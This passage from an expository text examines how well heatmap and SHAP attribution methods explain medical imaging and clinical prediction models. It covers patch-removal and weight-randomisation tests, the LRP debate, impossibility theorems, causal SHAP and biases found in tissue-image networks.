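Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the filler matters. They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, then tested seven heatmap methods, not including LRP or SHAP, on 116 scans. They removed patches in four ways: painting them black, painting them white, filling them with the darkest value in the image, or excluding them from the transformer's attention computation, which needs no filler. The table gives the area under the curve, where lower is better, for removal in random order and for three of the methods.

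| Way of removing patches | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the image | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Excluded from attention | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM beats random order by 0.008, and HiResCAM, designed as a more faithful Grad-CAM, does slightly worse than random. With patches excluded from attention, Grad-CAM's lead grows to 0.176. The way patches are removed greatly affects how far any method appears to beat chance, but Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are the best two in every row and never differ by more than 0.01, well within the margin of error. Poolpol and colleagues draw a slightly different conclusion, that the ranking of methods depends on how patches are removed.

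In the same experiment, the maps' appearance was a poor guide to their scores. In a malignant example, all the methods that explain a particular class highlighted the lesion, although their scores on the test set differed widely. In a scan without a lesion, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout produced visibly different maps despite their nearly equal scores. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so these results may not hold for more accurate models.

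Removal tests also give misleading results when the image contains the same evidence twice. If pneumonia affects both lungs, blanking out one lung may leave the score unchanged, because the other is enough. An attribution that correctly highlighted the first lung would then fail the test. Klotz and colleagues describe this problem for types of land that cover much of a photograph.

To avoid testing a network on unfamiliar images, Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the top-ranked pixels from all the training images and training a new network on what remains. If its accuracy hardly falls, the pixels were not important. Several well-known methods did about as badly as random rankings. However, the new network may learn to use evidence that the original ignored, so the test reveals more about the information in the images than about the network a hospital would run.

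### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, keep the image the same and randomise the model's weights. They compute a heatmap with the trained network, replace the weights of its last layer with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again. They then randomise the next layer down, and so on to the first, comparing each new map with the original. The weights contain everything the network learned, so a map that stays the same when they are randomised cannot depend on what the network learned.

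In a second version of the test, a network is trained on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of those labels. If a heatmap looks the same for this network as for a properly trained one, the heatmap cannot explain how images relate to their labels. The paper's medical example is an explanation that stays the same when diagnoses are randomly reassigned to CT scans, and so explains nothing about diagnosis.

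Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back, gave practically the same map throughout. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model at all. (A later group found a bug in the code that exaggerated this result for the early layers, but confirmed that the maps do not change when one randomises the last layer.)

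With gradient times input, the shape of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution still resembled the original. But the signs of the attributions changed almost at once, and the rank correlation with signs included fell to zero. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, so some of the picture remains visible whatever the gradient is.

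Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP, but their result bears on its basic rule, which equals gradient times input in ReLU networks. A recognisable organ in such a heatmap is no evidence that the network learned anything about the organ. The information is in the pattern of red and blue, which is lost in a map that shows only the strength of each pixel.

### Why some LRP rules ignore the last layers

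Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested LRP in *When Explanations Lie* and found that several of its rules produce almost the same heatmap whatever the later layers compute. They also proved that, under mild conditions, this must happen with the positive-only rule in a deep enough network.

Under that rule, each neuron passes its relevance down in positive fractions that add up to 1. Suppose every layer has two neurons, A and B. Neuron A passes 70% of its relevance to the A below it and 30% to the B below it, while neuron B passes 40% to A and 60% to B. An explanation of class A starts with all the relevance in neuron A, and an explanation of class B starts with all of it in neuron B.

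| Layers passed | Explaining class A: share in A, share in B | Explaining class B: share in A, share in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| 1 | 70%, 30% | 40%, 60% |
| 2 | 61%, 39% | 52%, 48% |
| 5 | 57.2%, 42.8% | 57.0%, 43.0% |

After five layers the two explanations are nearly identical. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. That matrix turns every starting point into the same pattern. The last layers can change that pattern's overall strength or flip its sign, but rescaling the colours hides differences in strength. Negative fractions can prevent this convergence. If A passes 150% to A and −50% to B, and B does the reverse, the gap between the two explanations doubles at every layer.

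Sixt and colleagues measured the effect by starting from two random patterns of relevance and checking how similar they had become on the way down. They used 200 photographs and a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns differ only in strength. For nearly all the methods they tested on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another image network, the similarity reached at least 0.99. The basic rule and DeepLIFT were the clear exceptions. Their results for LRP differ by rule:

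| Method | Does the map depend on the later layers? |
| --- | --- |
| LRP, basic rule | Yes |
| LRP, positive-only | Hardly |
| LRP, alpha-beta with α = 2, β = −1 | Hardly |
| LRP, basic rule near the output and positive-only or alpha-beta below | Partly in VGG-16, little in ResNet-50 |
| DeepLIFT | Yes |

The fourth row matters most because mixed rules are common in practice. Randomizing the weights of VGG-16 did change these maps, but mainly by making whole regions brighter or dimmer, while the detail within each region stayed much the same. The table does not include the gamma rule. It also leaves out SHAP values computed by querying a model, since the argument concerns only methods that alter the backward pass. Deep SHAP does work backwards, but Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that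 its maps change when the weights do.

This problem may not invalidate every application. Sixt and colleagues mention a study that used the positive-only rule on brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease. They think the rule may be adequate there because simple local features predict the disease and the scans contain little evidence for any competing class.

### The defence of LRP

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replied that the fault lies largely with the randomisation test. Several of them, including Binder, had helped invent LRP. They first point out that guided backpropagation and LRP do badly when the model's weights are randomised but do well on a different test. In that test, they took 1,000 photographs and replaced the highest-ranked patches with blurred copies. The patches found by guided backpropagation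 and several versions of LRP mattered much more to the model's score than those found by gradients, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients.

One objection to the randomisation test is that noisy maps score well on it. Researchers often compare the maps from before and after randomisation using the structural similarity index, which depends on how much two images vary together. A map of pure noise doesn't vary together with any other image, so its similarity is low and it gets nearly the best possible score, although it explains nothing. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which may be why they pass the test.

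They also argue that a network keeps some of its original behaviour when its upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. When one group of activations is ten times as strong as another of the same size, their formula gives the weaker group about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one under random weights. In a network with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the old ones, so we should not expect a completely different heatmap.

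Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, and would keep the test as a yes-or-no check. They object to using the degree of change to rank methods, and their case on that point is convincing. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) support it in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, where they found that the test's result depends on the task. When they used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, even guided backpropagation passed.

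The reply is much weaker against Sixt and colleagues, because noise in the similarity index cannot explain part of their evidence. They used the positive-only rule on a VGG-16 network, without randomizing any weights, to explain "Persian cat" and then "King Charles spaniel" for the same photograph, and got practically the same map for both.

The two sets of results conflict less than the titles suggest, because most of these photographs have one main object. A map that outlines the object will highlight patches whose blurring lowers the score, even if the map would look the same for any other class. Guided backpropagation is the best evidence for this reading, since it does well in the blurring test but barely depends on the last layer. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly proposes that such maps show which information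 in the image the network used, not how much each input counted. If so, a positive-only heatmap can still show a doctor which parts of the image contained information the network used.

### Planting a known signal

The tests so far lack a correct answer to compare with. A researcher can create one by building images in which she controls which features predict the label. She then trains a network on these images and checks whether the heatmap highlights those features.

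In *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network to grade artificial brain tumours, which were round for a lower grade and irregular for a high grade. Each case had four types of MRI image. The tumour's shape matched the label every time in the T1C images and 70% of the time in the FLAIR images, while the other two types gave no clue. The network could have used either T1C or FLAIR, so they tested it on cases where only one of the two matched the label. It was right 99% of the time when only the T1C shape matched and never when only the FLAIR shape did, which showed that it had learned to use T1C alone.

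A heatmap's score was the share of its T1C part that lay on the tumour. None of the 16 methods averaged above 0.5. Guided backpropagation had the highest average, 0.49, while Kernel SHAP averaged 0.08 and Shapley value sampling averaged 0.10.

A planted signal is usually simpler than disease. Here it was a compact shape with a known outline, which suits a method that draws outlines. It is also uncertain how well the results apply to real patients, because the methods' rankings on artificial and real tumours were almost uncorrelated (0.08 and −0.05 on two measures).

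Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) get closer to real cases in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* by removing a signal instead of adding one. They took chest X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around findings. They then used models that answer questions about images, and asked them whether a given finding was present. They kept an image only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when an image editor erased the finding inside the box, and kept its answer when the editor altered the area outside. In the images they kept, the box therefore contains evidence that the model needed.

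This left 3,940 samples for six models, on which they tested 11 attribution methods. They turned each map into boxes and measured the overlap with the expert's box as the area both cover divided by the area either covers. The figures below are for direct yes-or-no answers on three collections of X-rays.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP | 5.7% | 1.9% | 4.1% |
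| Integrated Gradients | 11.7% | 9.4% | 13.1% |
| Occlusion (covering one area at a time) | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| MedFocus, their own method | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

The fourth row's scores are less impressive than they look, because that method's boxes presumably covered nearly the whole X-ray. They contained at least 99.9% of the expert's area in every collection. Marking the whole X-ray therefore seems to score higher than LRP on all three collections. Turning a map into boxes may put LRP at a disadvantage, since its relevance is often scattered over single pixels. But this is unlikely to fully explain its low scores, because only 23% of the area LRP marked on ImaGenome lay inside the expert's box, and boxes placed at random would probably have done better.

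Xiong and colleagues tested one way of applying LRP to large models that produce text, so their figures do not measure how LRP performs on an ordinary tumour classifier. MedFocus, which covers one anatomical region at a time, may also have had an advantage on ImaGenome, because its list of regions comes from that collection.

### Sixteen heatmap methods on brain and knee scans

The artificial tumours were one part of a larger evaluation by Jin and colleagues, who first drew up guidelines for explanations in clinical use. They based these on a study with 30 neurosurgeons, pilot experiments and earlier literature. The guidelines have five criteria:

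- Understandability: clinicians can read the explanation without technical training.
- Clinical relevance: it fits the way clinicians reason about a case.
- Truthfulness: it reflects how the model reached its decision. This is what the present text calls faithfulness.
- Informative plausibility: it looks reasonable when the model is right and unreasonable when the model is wrong.
- Computational efficiency: it arrives within the time clinicians can wait.

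An explanation has to be truthful about what the model used before its plausibility matters. Doctors tend to accept a prediction if its explanation looks reasonable, so a developer who chooses the method with the most reasonable-looking maps may make wrong predictions more convincing.

The evaluation covered two tasks. One was grading gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from four types of MRI image per patient. The other was detecting tears in the meniscus, a cartilage in the knee, from three views per patient. For each task, Jin and colleagues trained five networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The brain networks averaged 89% accuracy. The knee networks had an area under the ROC curve of 0.79, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

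They tested all 16 methods on the brain task and 12 on the knee task. They did not include LRP, though gradient times input is closely related to its basic rule. The removal columns show each method's average margin over random order across the five networks, with the standard deviation between networks.

| Method | Removal test, brain | Removal test, knee | Seconds per brain scan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
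| Guided backpropagation | 0.53 ± 0.09 | −0.04 ± 0.03 | 2 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.51 ± 0.10 | 0.00 ± 0.04 | 2,205 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.31 ± 0.10 | 0.00 ± 0.03 | 243 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.18 ± 0.12 | −0.02 ± 0.03 | 8 |
| Gradient times input | 0.16 ± 0.11 | −0.05 ± 0.03 | 2 |

On the knee scans, no method did better than a random heatmap. A method's rank on one task correlated only weakly with its rank on the other (0.24, which could easily be chance). Speed varied widely, and Shapley value sampling took 37 minutes for one brain scan.

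Neurosurgeons had said that an explanation should show which type of image mattered most to the model. Jin and colleagues measured this by removing whole image types and computing each type's Shapley value from the change in performance, then compared these values with the heatmaps. The methods' average correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.72 on the brain task and from −0.52 to 0.35 on the knee task, where Shapley value sampling, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored highest. Because the heatmaps were compared with Shapley values, the test may have favoured these methods.

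The heatmaps did not help to spot mistakes either. Occlusion on the brain scans came closest. Its typical agreement with doctors' annotations, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.55 when the network was right and 0.24 when it was wrong, but the two groups overlapped too much for a doctor to tell from a single heatmap whether the network was right. For Kernel SHAP the figures were 0.20 and 0.15, a difference that could be due to chance. On the knee scans, no method separated right from wrong predictions. The neurosurgeons also disagreed about which heatmaps were good. Their agreement score was 0.009, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

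Jin and colleagues concluded that the heatmap methods were not ready for clinical use. Doctors understood the heatmaps, but these showed only where something was, not what was wrong with it. They also did not reliably reflect what the model had used, and doctors could not spot the model's errors by judging how plausible the heatmaps looked.

This conclusion seems right, although the removal results on the knee scans need some caution. The researchers filled removed areas with the average brightness on knee scans and with zeros on brain scans, and the breast MRI experiment showed that a poor filler can make good and random rankings look alike. Guided backpropagation also did best overall on the brain task, which is awkward because its output barely depends on a network's last layer. Developers therefore can't safely choose a method because it did best in somebody else's evaluation. They have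 to run the tests on their own model and kind of scan, and passing only one test is weak evidence that a method reports what the model used.

### How much SHAP values vary

SHAP values can also change between runs for the same patient and question. One cause is random sampling. In the first lactate example, the exact values were 20 points for lactate and 15 for blood pressure. Software that sampled 25 random feature orders would typically miss lactate's value by about 2 points, and in roughly 11% of runs it would rank blood pressure above lactate. With 100 orders, that reversal would happen in fewer than 1% of runs. Sampling is unnecessary with only two features, but a larger model may well have two features with values this close.

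The size of the background group affects how much a SHAP value varies from one sample to another. In the earlier logistic regression, lactate's SHAP value of 1.4 depended on the background group's average lactate. Suppose lactate has a standard deviation of 2 among patients. If the developer draws 10 background patients at random, the SHAP value will usually fall between 0.9 and 1.9. With 100 patients, the range narrows to about 1.2 to 1.6. According to the pathology review, SHAP's faithfulness for tissue also depends on how the developer samples the background and defines the features.

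A small training cohort adds uncertainty that more sampling cannot remove, because the model's weights are themselves uncertain. If a study of 1,000 patients estimates the lactate weight of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.05, the SHAP value of 1.4 has a 95% range of about 1.1 to 1.7. With 100 patients, the standard error would be about 0.16 and the range 0.3 to 2.5. The SHAP value would still correctly describe the fitted model, but another 100 patients from the same hospital could have produced a very different chart.

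Retraining on the same data can have a similar effect. The ± figures in the table above measure it for five networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Gradient SHAP's lead over random order averaged 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.12, so its maps were considerably more useful for some networks than for others. With tabular data, the risk is greatest when features are strongly correlated. One trained model may rely on the diabetes diagnosis and another on the prescription, so that they predict equally well but have quite different SHAP values.

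Deliberate manipulation is a separate danger. Sarpong and Commey cite several studies in which researchers substantially altered explanations while hardly changing the predictions. Ordinary variation is easier to detect, because a developer can repeat the calculation with new random orders, new background patients and retrained models, and show the resulting range on each bar of the chart.

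## What an attribution shows about a patient

Clinicians can still draw wrong conclusions from a SHAP chart with exact values and a sensible background group. A large bar next to a laboratory value does not show that changing the value would lower the risk, that the model needed the value to reach its prediction, or that the value is part of what is making the patient ill.

### Would changing the value lower the risk?

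Potassium levels that are too low or too high are dangerous to the heart. Suppose a model predicts the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm from potassium alone: 30% for a low level, 5% for a normal level and 30% for a high level. If the three levels are equally common, the average risk is 21.7%. A patient with low potassium and a patient with high potassium then get the same SHAP value, 30 − 21.7 = +8.3 percentage points, even though the first needs more potassium and the second needs less.

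This example is unlikely to confuse a doctor, because the chart shows the potassium level next to the bar and she knows the normal range. But she gets the direction from her medical training, not from the bar. That training won't help with a feature whose safe range nobody knows, such as the activity of an obscure gene.

In a linear model, the chart does show the direction of a feature's effect. The earlier logistic regression gave lactate +1.4 because the patient's level was 3.5 mmol/L above average. Dividing 1.4 by 3.5 gives the weight, 0.4 per mmol/L, so a lower lactate always lowers the prediction. The potassium model has no such fixed weight.

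The size of the bar can also mislead. The table shows three versions of the potassium model that differ only in the risk they predict for people with high potassium, and the patient's potassium is low.

| Predicted risk at high potassium | Average risk | Patient's SHAP value | Change in predicted risk if potassium becomes normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 21.7% | +8.3 | −25 |
| 55% | 30% | 0 | −25 |
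| 85% | 40% | −10 | −25 |

Correcting the patient's potassium lowers the predicted risk from 30% to 5% in every version. The SHAP value changes because the average includes people with the opposite problem. In the version with 55%, a reader would conclude from the chart that potassium made no difference to this patient.

### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this problem as a theorem about what a user can infer from an attribution. Sarpong and Commey mistakenly summarize it as a theorem about which requirements a method can meet.

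Suppose a user wants to know how a prediction would respond to a limited change in one feature, for example whether it rises or falls as the feature increases. She decides using only the attribution and a rule, such as "a positive bar means that it rises". Let p be the probability that her rule is right on the rising model it handles worst, and let q be the same for falling models. The theorem is that p + q ≤ 1.

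Tossing a coin gives p = q = 0.5, and always answering "rises" gives p = 1 and q = 0. Both strategies give p + q = 1 without using the attribution, so no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee a higher total than guessing does.

The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions, like SHAP's, add up to the difference between the prediction and the background average. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if, for any model that is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Conditional SHAP is not linear when features are correlated, but it still has the problem because it is identical to interventional SHAP when features are independent.

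The proof also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the patient's value and that part of the background group lies outside the range the user is asking about. The family of models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with straight-line pieces further away, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. Much as in the table above, the proof keeps the model's behaviour near the patient fixed and adjusts the model elsewhere until the attribution takes any chosen value.

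The theorem concerns guarantees over a whole family of models, so it doesn't prove that SHAP misleads about a particular hospital's model. It does not apply to linear models. It also does not apply if a developer forces the predicted risk to rise with lactate, although the direction is then known from that constraint rather than from the bar. Decision trees do not meet the assumptions as stated, because their output changes in steps, but the potassium model is a small decision tree and has the same problem.

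Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether SHAP also fails on models produced by ordinary training. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether raising or lowering it gave the higher output. They also tested whether attributions could identify the features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing on almost every dataset. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

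None of the datasets was clinical (they included credit applications, chess positions and handwritten digits), and the networks for the tabular data were small. We therefore can't infer from these experiments how often SHAP would mislead in a sepsis model, but they do suggest that the theorem is relevant beyond contrived models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds an impossibility result for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes giving attributions to groups of features instead.

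Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues made the inference that the theorem calls into question. They took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. The theorem does not strictly apply to yes-or-no criteria, but a criterion that improves a trial's result by 5 points when added first and worsens it by 5 when added last can still have a Shapley value of zero.

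### Asking the model directly

The simplest way to find out how changing a value would affect the prediction is to enter the new value and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this and calculate how many runs it takes. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and the question is whether changing a feature by up to 5% can change the output by 1%. By their formula, five random trials have a better than 90% chance of detecting such an effect for one feature, but about 20,000 are needed for ten features that vary together.

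An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how a model's prediction for one patient changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, drew ICE curves for a random forest that predicts heart disease, using data on 270 patients. One patient, aged 56 with a resting blood pressure of 130, had a predicted probability of 66%. Blood pressure had a SHAP value close to zero, but the patient's ICE curve rose at higher pressures. Both results were correct, but a doctor who took the near-zero SHAP value to mean that this patient's blood pressure could rise without affecting the prediction would have been wrong.

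For some other patients, the predicted risk fell as blood pressure rose from 100. Wright and colleagues caution that the curves describe the trained model and may not show causal effects. Changing one feature while fixing the rest can also produce combinations of values that no real patient could have, as interventional SHAP does.

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change in the features that would produce a desired output. In the logistic regression, the patient with a lactate of 5.0 and a systolic pressure of 90 had a predicted risk of 50%. To bring it down to 20%, the score has to fall by about 1.4. Lowering lactate to 1.5 would do that, as would raising the pressure to 125, or changing lactate to 3.25 and the pressure to 107.5. All three answers are correct, so the developer has to decide what counts as a small change and which features may change, excluding those, such as age,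 that a patient can't alter.

A counterfactual explanation is a better answer than a bar chart when a patient asks what would have to be different. But it still describes changes to the software's inputs, so a drug that lowered lactate and did nothing else would count as a solution.

### Did the model need the feature?

A clinician who doubts a test result may want to know whether a model's prediction depended on it. Suppose a model grades the urgency of chest pain from 0 to 4, using a recent heart scan and an electrocardiogram (ECG). Each test has two possible results, and all four combinations are equally common.

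| Recent normal scan | Abnormal ECG | Urgency grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 4 |
| No | No | 0 |

The average grade is 1.5. A patient with a normal scan and an abnormal ECG gets grade 1. If only the scan is known, the average is 1, and if only the ECG is known, it is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The scan therefore adds −0.5 if it comes first and −1.5 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average of the two, −1. The ECG adds +1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its SHAP value is +0.5.

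The scan alone is enough to make this patient's grade 1, so the grade would be the same with a normal ECG. A clinician would probably misread the ECG's red bar as meaning that the abnormal ECG raised the grade. If the clinician suspected a misplaced electrode and repeated the ECG, the new result could not change the model's output.

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue from cases like this that SHAP misrepresents which features matter. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at the patient's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which nothing can be removed without losing sufficiency, and irrelevant otherwise. In the chest pain model, the scan alone is such a set, so the ECG is irrelevant for this patient.

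A companion paper, *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), gives a more extreme example. A decision tree with four yes-or-no features outputs 1 only if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four are 0, the output is 0. Changing the first feature leaves the output at 0, but changing any one of the others makes it 1. Yet the irrelevant first feature has a SHAP value of 0.17, the largest in size, while the three relevant ones have −0.12 each.

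They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger SHAP value than a relevant one in at least one case. Each function has 16 cases, so this figure makes the problem look more common than it is. Such a reversal occurs in at most 10% of all cases, and an irrelevant feature ranks first in only 0.16%. Most of these functions are also arbitrary patterns that no medical model would resemble.

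SHAP's defenders can reply that it is meant to explain the distance from the average prediction, not to measure sufficiency. Among all chest pain patients, learning that the ECG is abnormal raises the expected grade from 1.5 to 2.5, and SHAP credits the ECG for that increase. In the four-feature tree, every case with output 1 has a 0 in the first feature, so a 0 there makes an output of 1 more likely until the other features are known.

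This reply seems right about the mathematics. Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" for explanation, but their examples show only that, under their definition of relevance, SHAP values do not measure it. But the reply doesn't help the clinician with the doubtful ECG, because her question is about sufficiency.

Sufficient sets also have limits in medicine. Few features can be left out if the output has to stay at exactly 34%, so the method needs a class or a threshold, such as "above 30%". Even then, the guarantee covers every combination of the other features, including combinations that no patient has, and if many features interact in the model, the sufficient set may have to include nearly all of them. Finding the set can also take a lot of computation. To check a single doubtful value, it is easier to run the model with the alternative values.

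### Does the feature cause the disease?

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. As Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015, one of the models learned that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

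That model consisted of readable rules, so nobody needed SHAP to find the problem, but a SHAP chart would have shown the same pattern. Suppose 10% of patients have asthma, and a model predicts a 5% risk for them and 11% for everyone else. The average prediction is 10.4%, so SHAP assigns asthma −5.4 percentage points for a patient who has it. That bar correctly describes the model, and it might well make a lung specialist suspicious, but it doesn't show that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

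Adding treatment to the features would not solve this, because the model has to make its prediction before anyone chooses the treatment. Data from more patients would only make the estimate of 5% more precise.

In *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, Attieh, Al Hazzouri and colleagues (2026) describe a recent model with a similar problem. It predicts heart complications in 4,960 patients who received a type of cancer immunotherapy, and its reported features include the absence of treatment with ACE inhibitors or diuretics. Doctors prescribe these drugs for high blood pressure and heart failure, among other conditions. According to the review, the absence of treatment is therefore more plausibly a marker of a patient's heart condition, or of the reasons for prescribing, than a cause of complications. The review also warns that a high SHAP value does not explain why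 a particular patient's heart was damaged.

### What causal versions of SHAP add

Causal versions of SHAP use a diagram of which features affect which others. Their value function is the average prediction if someone set the known features to the patient's values in the real world and the remaining features changed as a result. In interventional SHAP, setting one feature never changes another.

The earlier diabetes example, where diagnosis and prescription always occur together, shows the difference. The diagnosis leads to the prescription. For a patient who has both, the table compares two models, one that outputs 1 if there is a diagnosis and one that outputs 1 if there is a prescription. Each cell gives the value for the diagnosis, then the value for the prescription.

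| Version of SHAP | Model uses only the diagnosis | Model uses only the prescription |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Causal | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Asymmetric | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |

Causal SHAP gives the diagnosis credit in the model that uses only the prescription, because a diagnosis leads to a prescription, which changes the output. It gives the prescription no credit in the other model, because a prescription does not cause diabetes. The asymmetric version needs less information. It uses conditional SHAP's value function but counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects, so in this example the diagnosis gets all the credit in both models.

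Causal SHAP's attributions depend on the causal diagram. If a developer drew the arrow from the prescription to the diagnosis, causal SHAP would credit the prescription in the model that uses only the diagnosis. With real data, the developer also has to assume that no unmeasured factor affects two of the features, or that the data contain enough information to correct for it. Sarpong and Commey note that authors rarely state the assumptions under which an attribution becomes causal, and that these assumptions hold even more rarely. For a model with 20 laboratory values, few physicians would agree on every arrow.

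Causal SHAP explains the model's prediction, not the patient's outcome, so even a perfect causal diagram would not have corrected the pneumonia model. The model predicts a lower risk for people with asthma, so asthma would keep its negative SHAP value. In a sense this is the right causal answer, because having asthma did make survival more likely in hospitals that sent such patients to intensive care. But a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know how the patient would fare at home. To estimate that, researchers would need a trial or data on similar patients who received different care.

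### The same inferences from a heatmap

Because LRP's basic rule equals gradient times input in ReLU networks, red on a pixel with a positive value means that brightening the pixel slightly would raise the score. Under the other rules, red does not reliably mean this. In the two-input network from the LRP section, the positive-only rule gave x₁ a third of the score, although the score stays at 5 for any x₁ above 0.5. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not cover LRP, which divides the whole score, but this does not mean a heatmap can be used to predict the effect of larger changes. A pathologist is more likely to ask what the network would output if the nuclei were smaller, which would change thousands of pixels at once.

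A heatmap does not show whether the network needed a region either. Suppose a network detects lesions in two places, x₁ and x₂, and its score is 1 if there is a lesion in either place or in both:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

For a patient with both lesions, x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the score is 2 − 1 = 1. The positive-only rule gives each lesion 0.5, although removing just one would leave the score at 1. The basic rule gives each lesion 1 through the first neuron and −1 through the second, for a total of 0, and assigns the entire score to the bias. Neither lesion is coloured on the resulting heatmap, although either one alone would produce the same score.

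Causal conclusions are even harder to draw from pixels. Suppose a network uses chest X-rays to predict death, and its heatmaps mark the breathing tube in red. Doctors insert the tube because the patient cannot breathe well enough, so the tube is a sign of severe illness, and removing it could kill the patient. Causal SHAP needs a diagram of how the features affect one another, and nobody can draw one for a million pixels.

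A heatmap shows only locations, so newer versions of LRP are designed to separate concepts, such as nucleus size and stain colour. Another approach is to use software to alter the image of the slide until the network's answer changes, which produces a counterfactual image. If the nuclei are smaller in the altered image and nothing else has changed, a pathologist can infer that their size affected the answer. If the stain is also paler, she still can't tell which of the two the network used.

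## What the methods have revealed in medical models

Attributions are a poor guide to what would help a patient, but they can help a developer discover that a model relies on something it should not. To confirm this, the developer has to change the data or the model and measure the effect. Researchers did this in only some of the medical cases below, and they often knew about the fault before computing any attributions.

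### Three biases in tissue images

In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020) trained networks to classify small square patches of stained slides as tumour or healthy tissue in melanoma, breast cancer and lung cancer. Each cancer's dataset had between 2,748 and 26,746 patches from between 38 and 72 patients. The researchers produced heatmaps using LRP's epsilon rule in the last layer and the positive-only rule in the layers below it.

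The researchers already knew about the three biases they studied next, so these experiments test whether a heatmap makes a known fault visible, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

One bias arose because the labels of 2,116 breast tissue images described only the cell at the centre. An image with a healthy cell in the middle and cancer cells around it therefore counted as healthy. Hägele and colleagues strengthened this bias by leaving out the usual random shifts of the training images. Relevance gathered at the centre of the heatmaps, and the network sometimes missed cancer cells elsewhere. An ordinary test did not reveal this because the test images were labelled the same way. The researchers then trained a second network on random crops, so the labelled cell was no longer always at the centre. Relevance spread out, and the area under the ROC curve improved by 5%.

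A single heatmap doesn't seem to be enough to detect this bias, although Hägele and colleagues think it is. A sound network would also produce a red centre if the only cancer cell was there. To detect the bias, either a pathologist has to notice cancer cells near the edge that stayed colourless, or many heatmaps have to be averaged.

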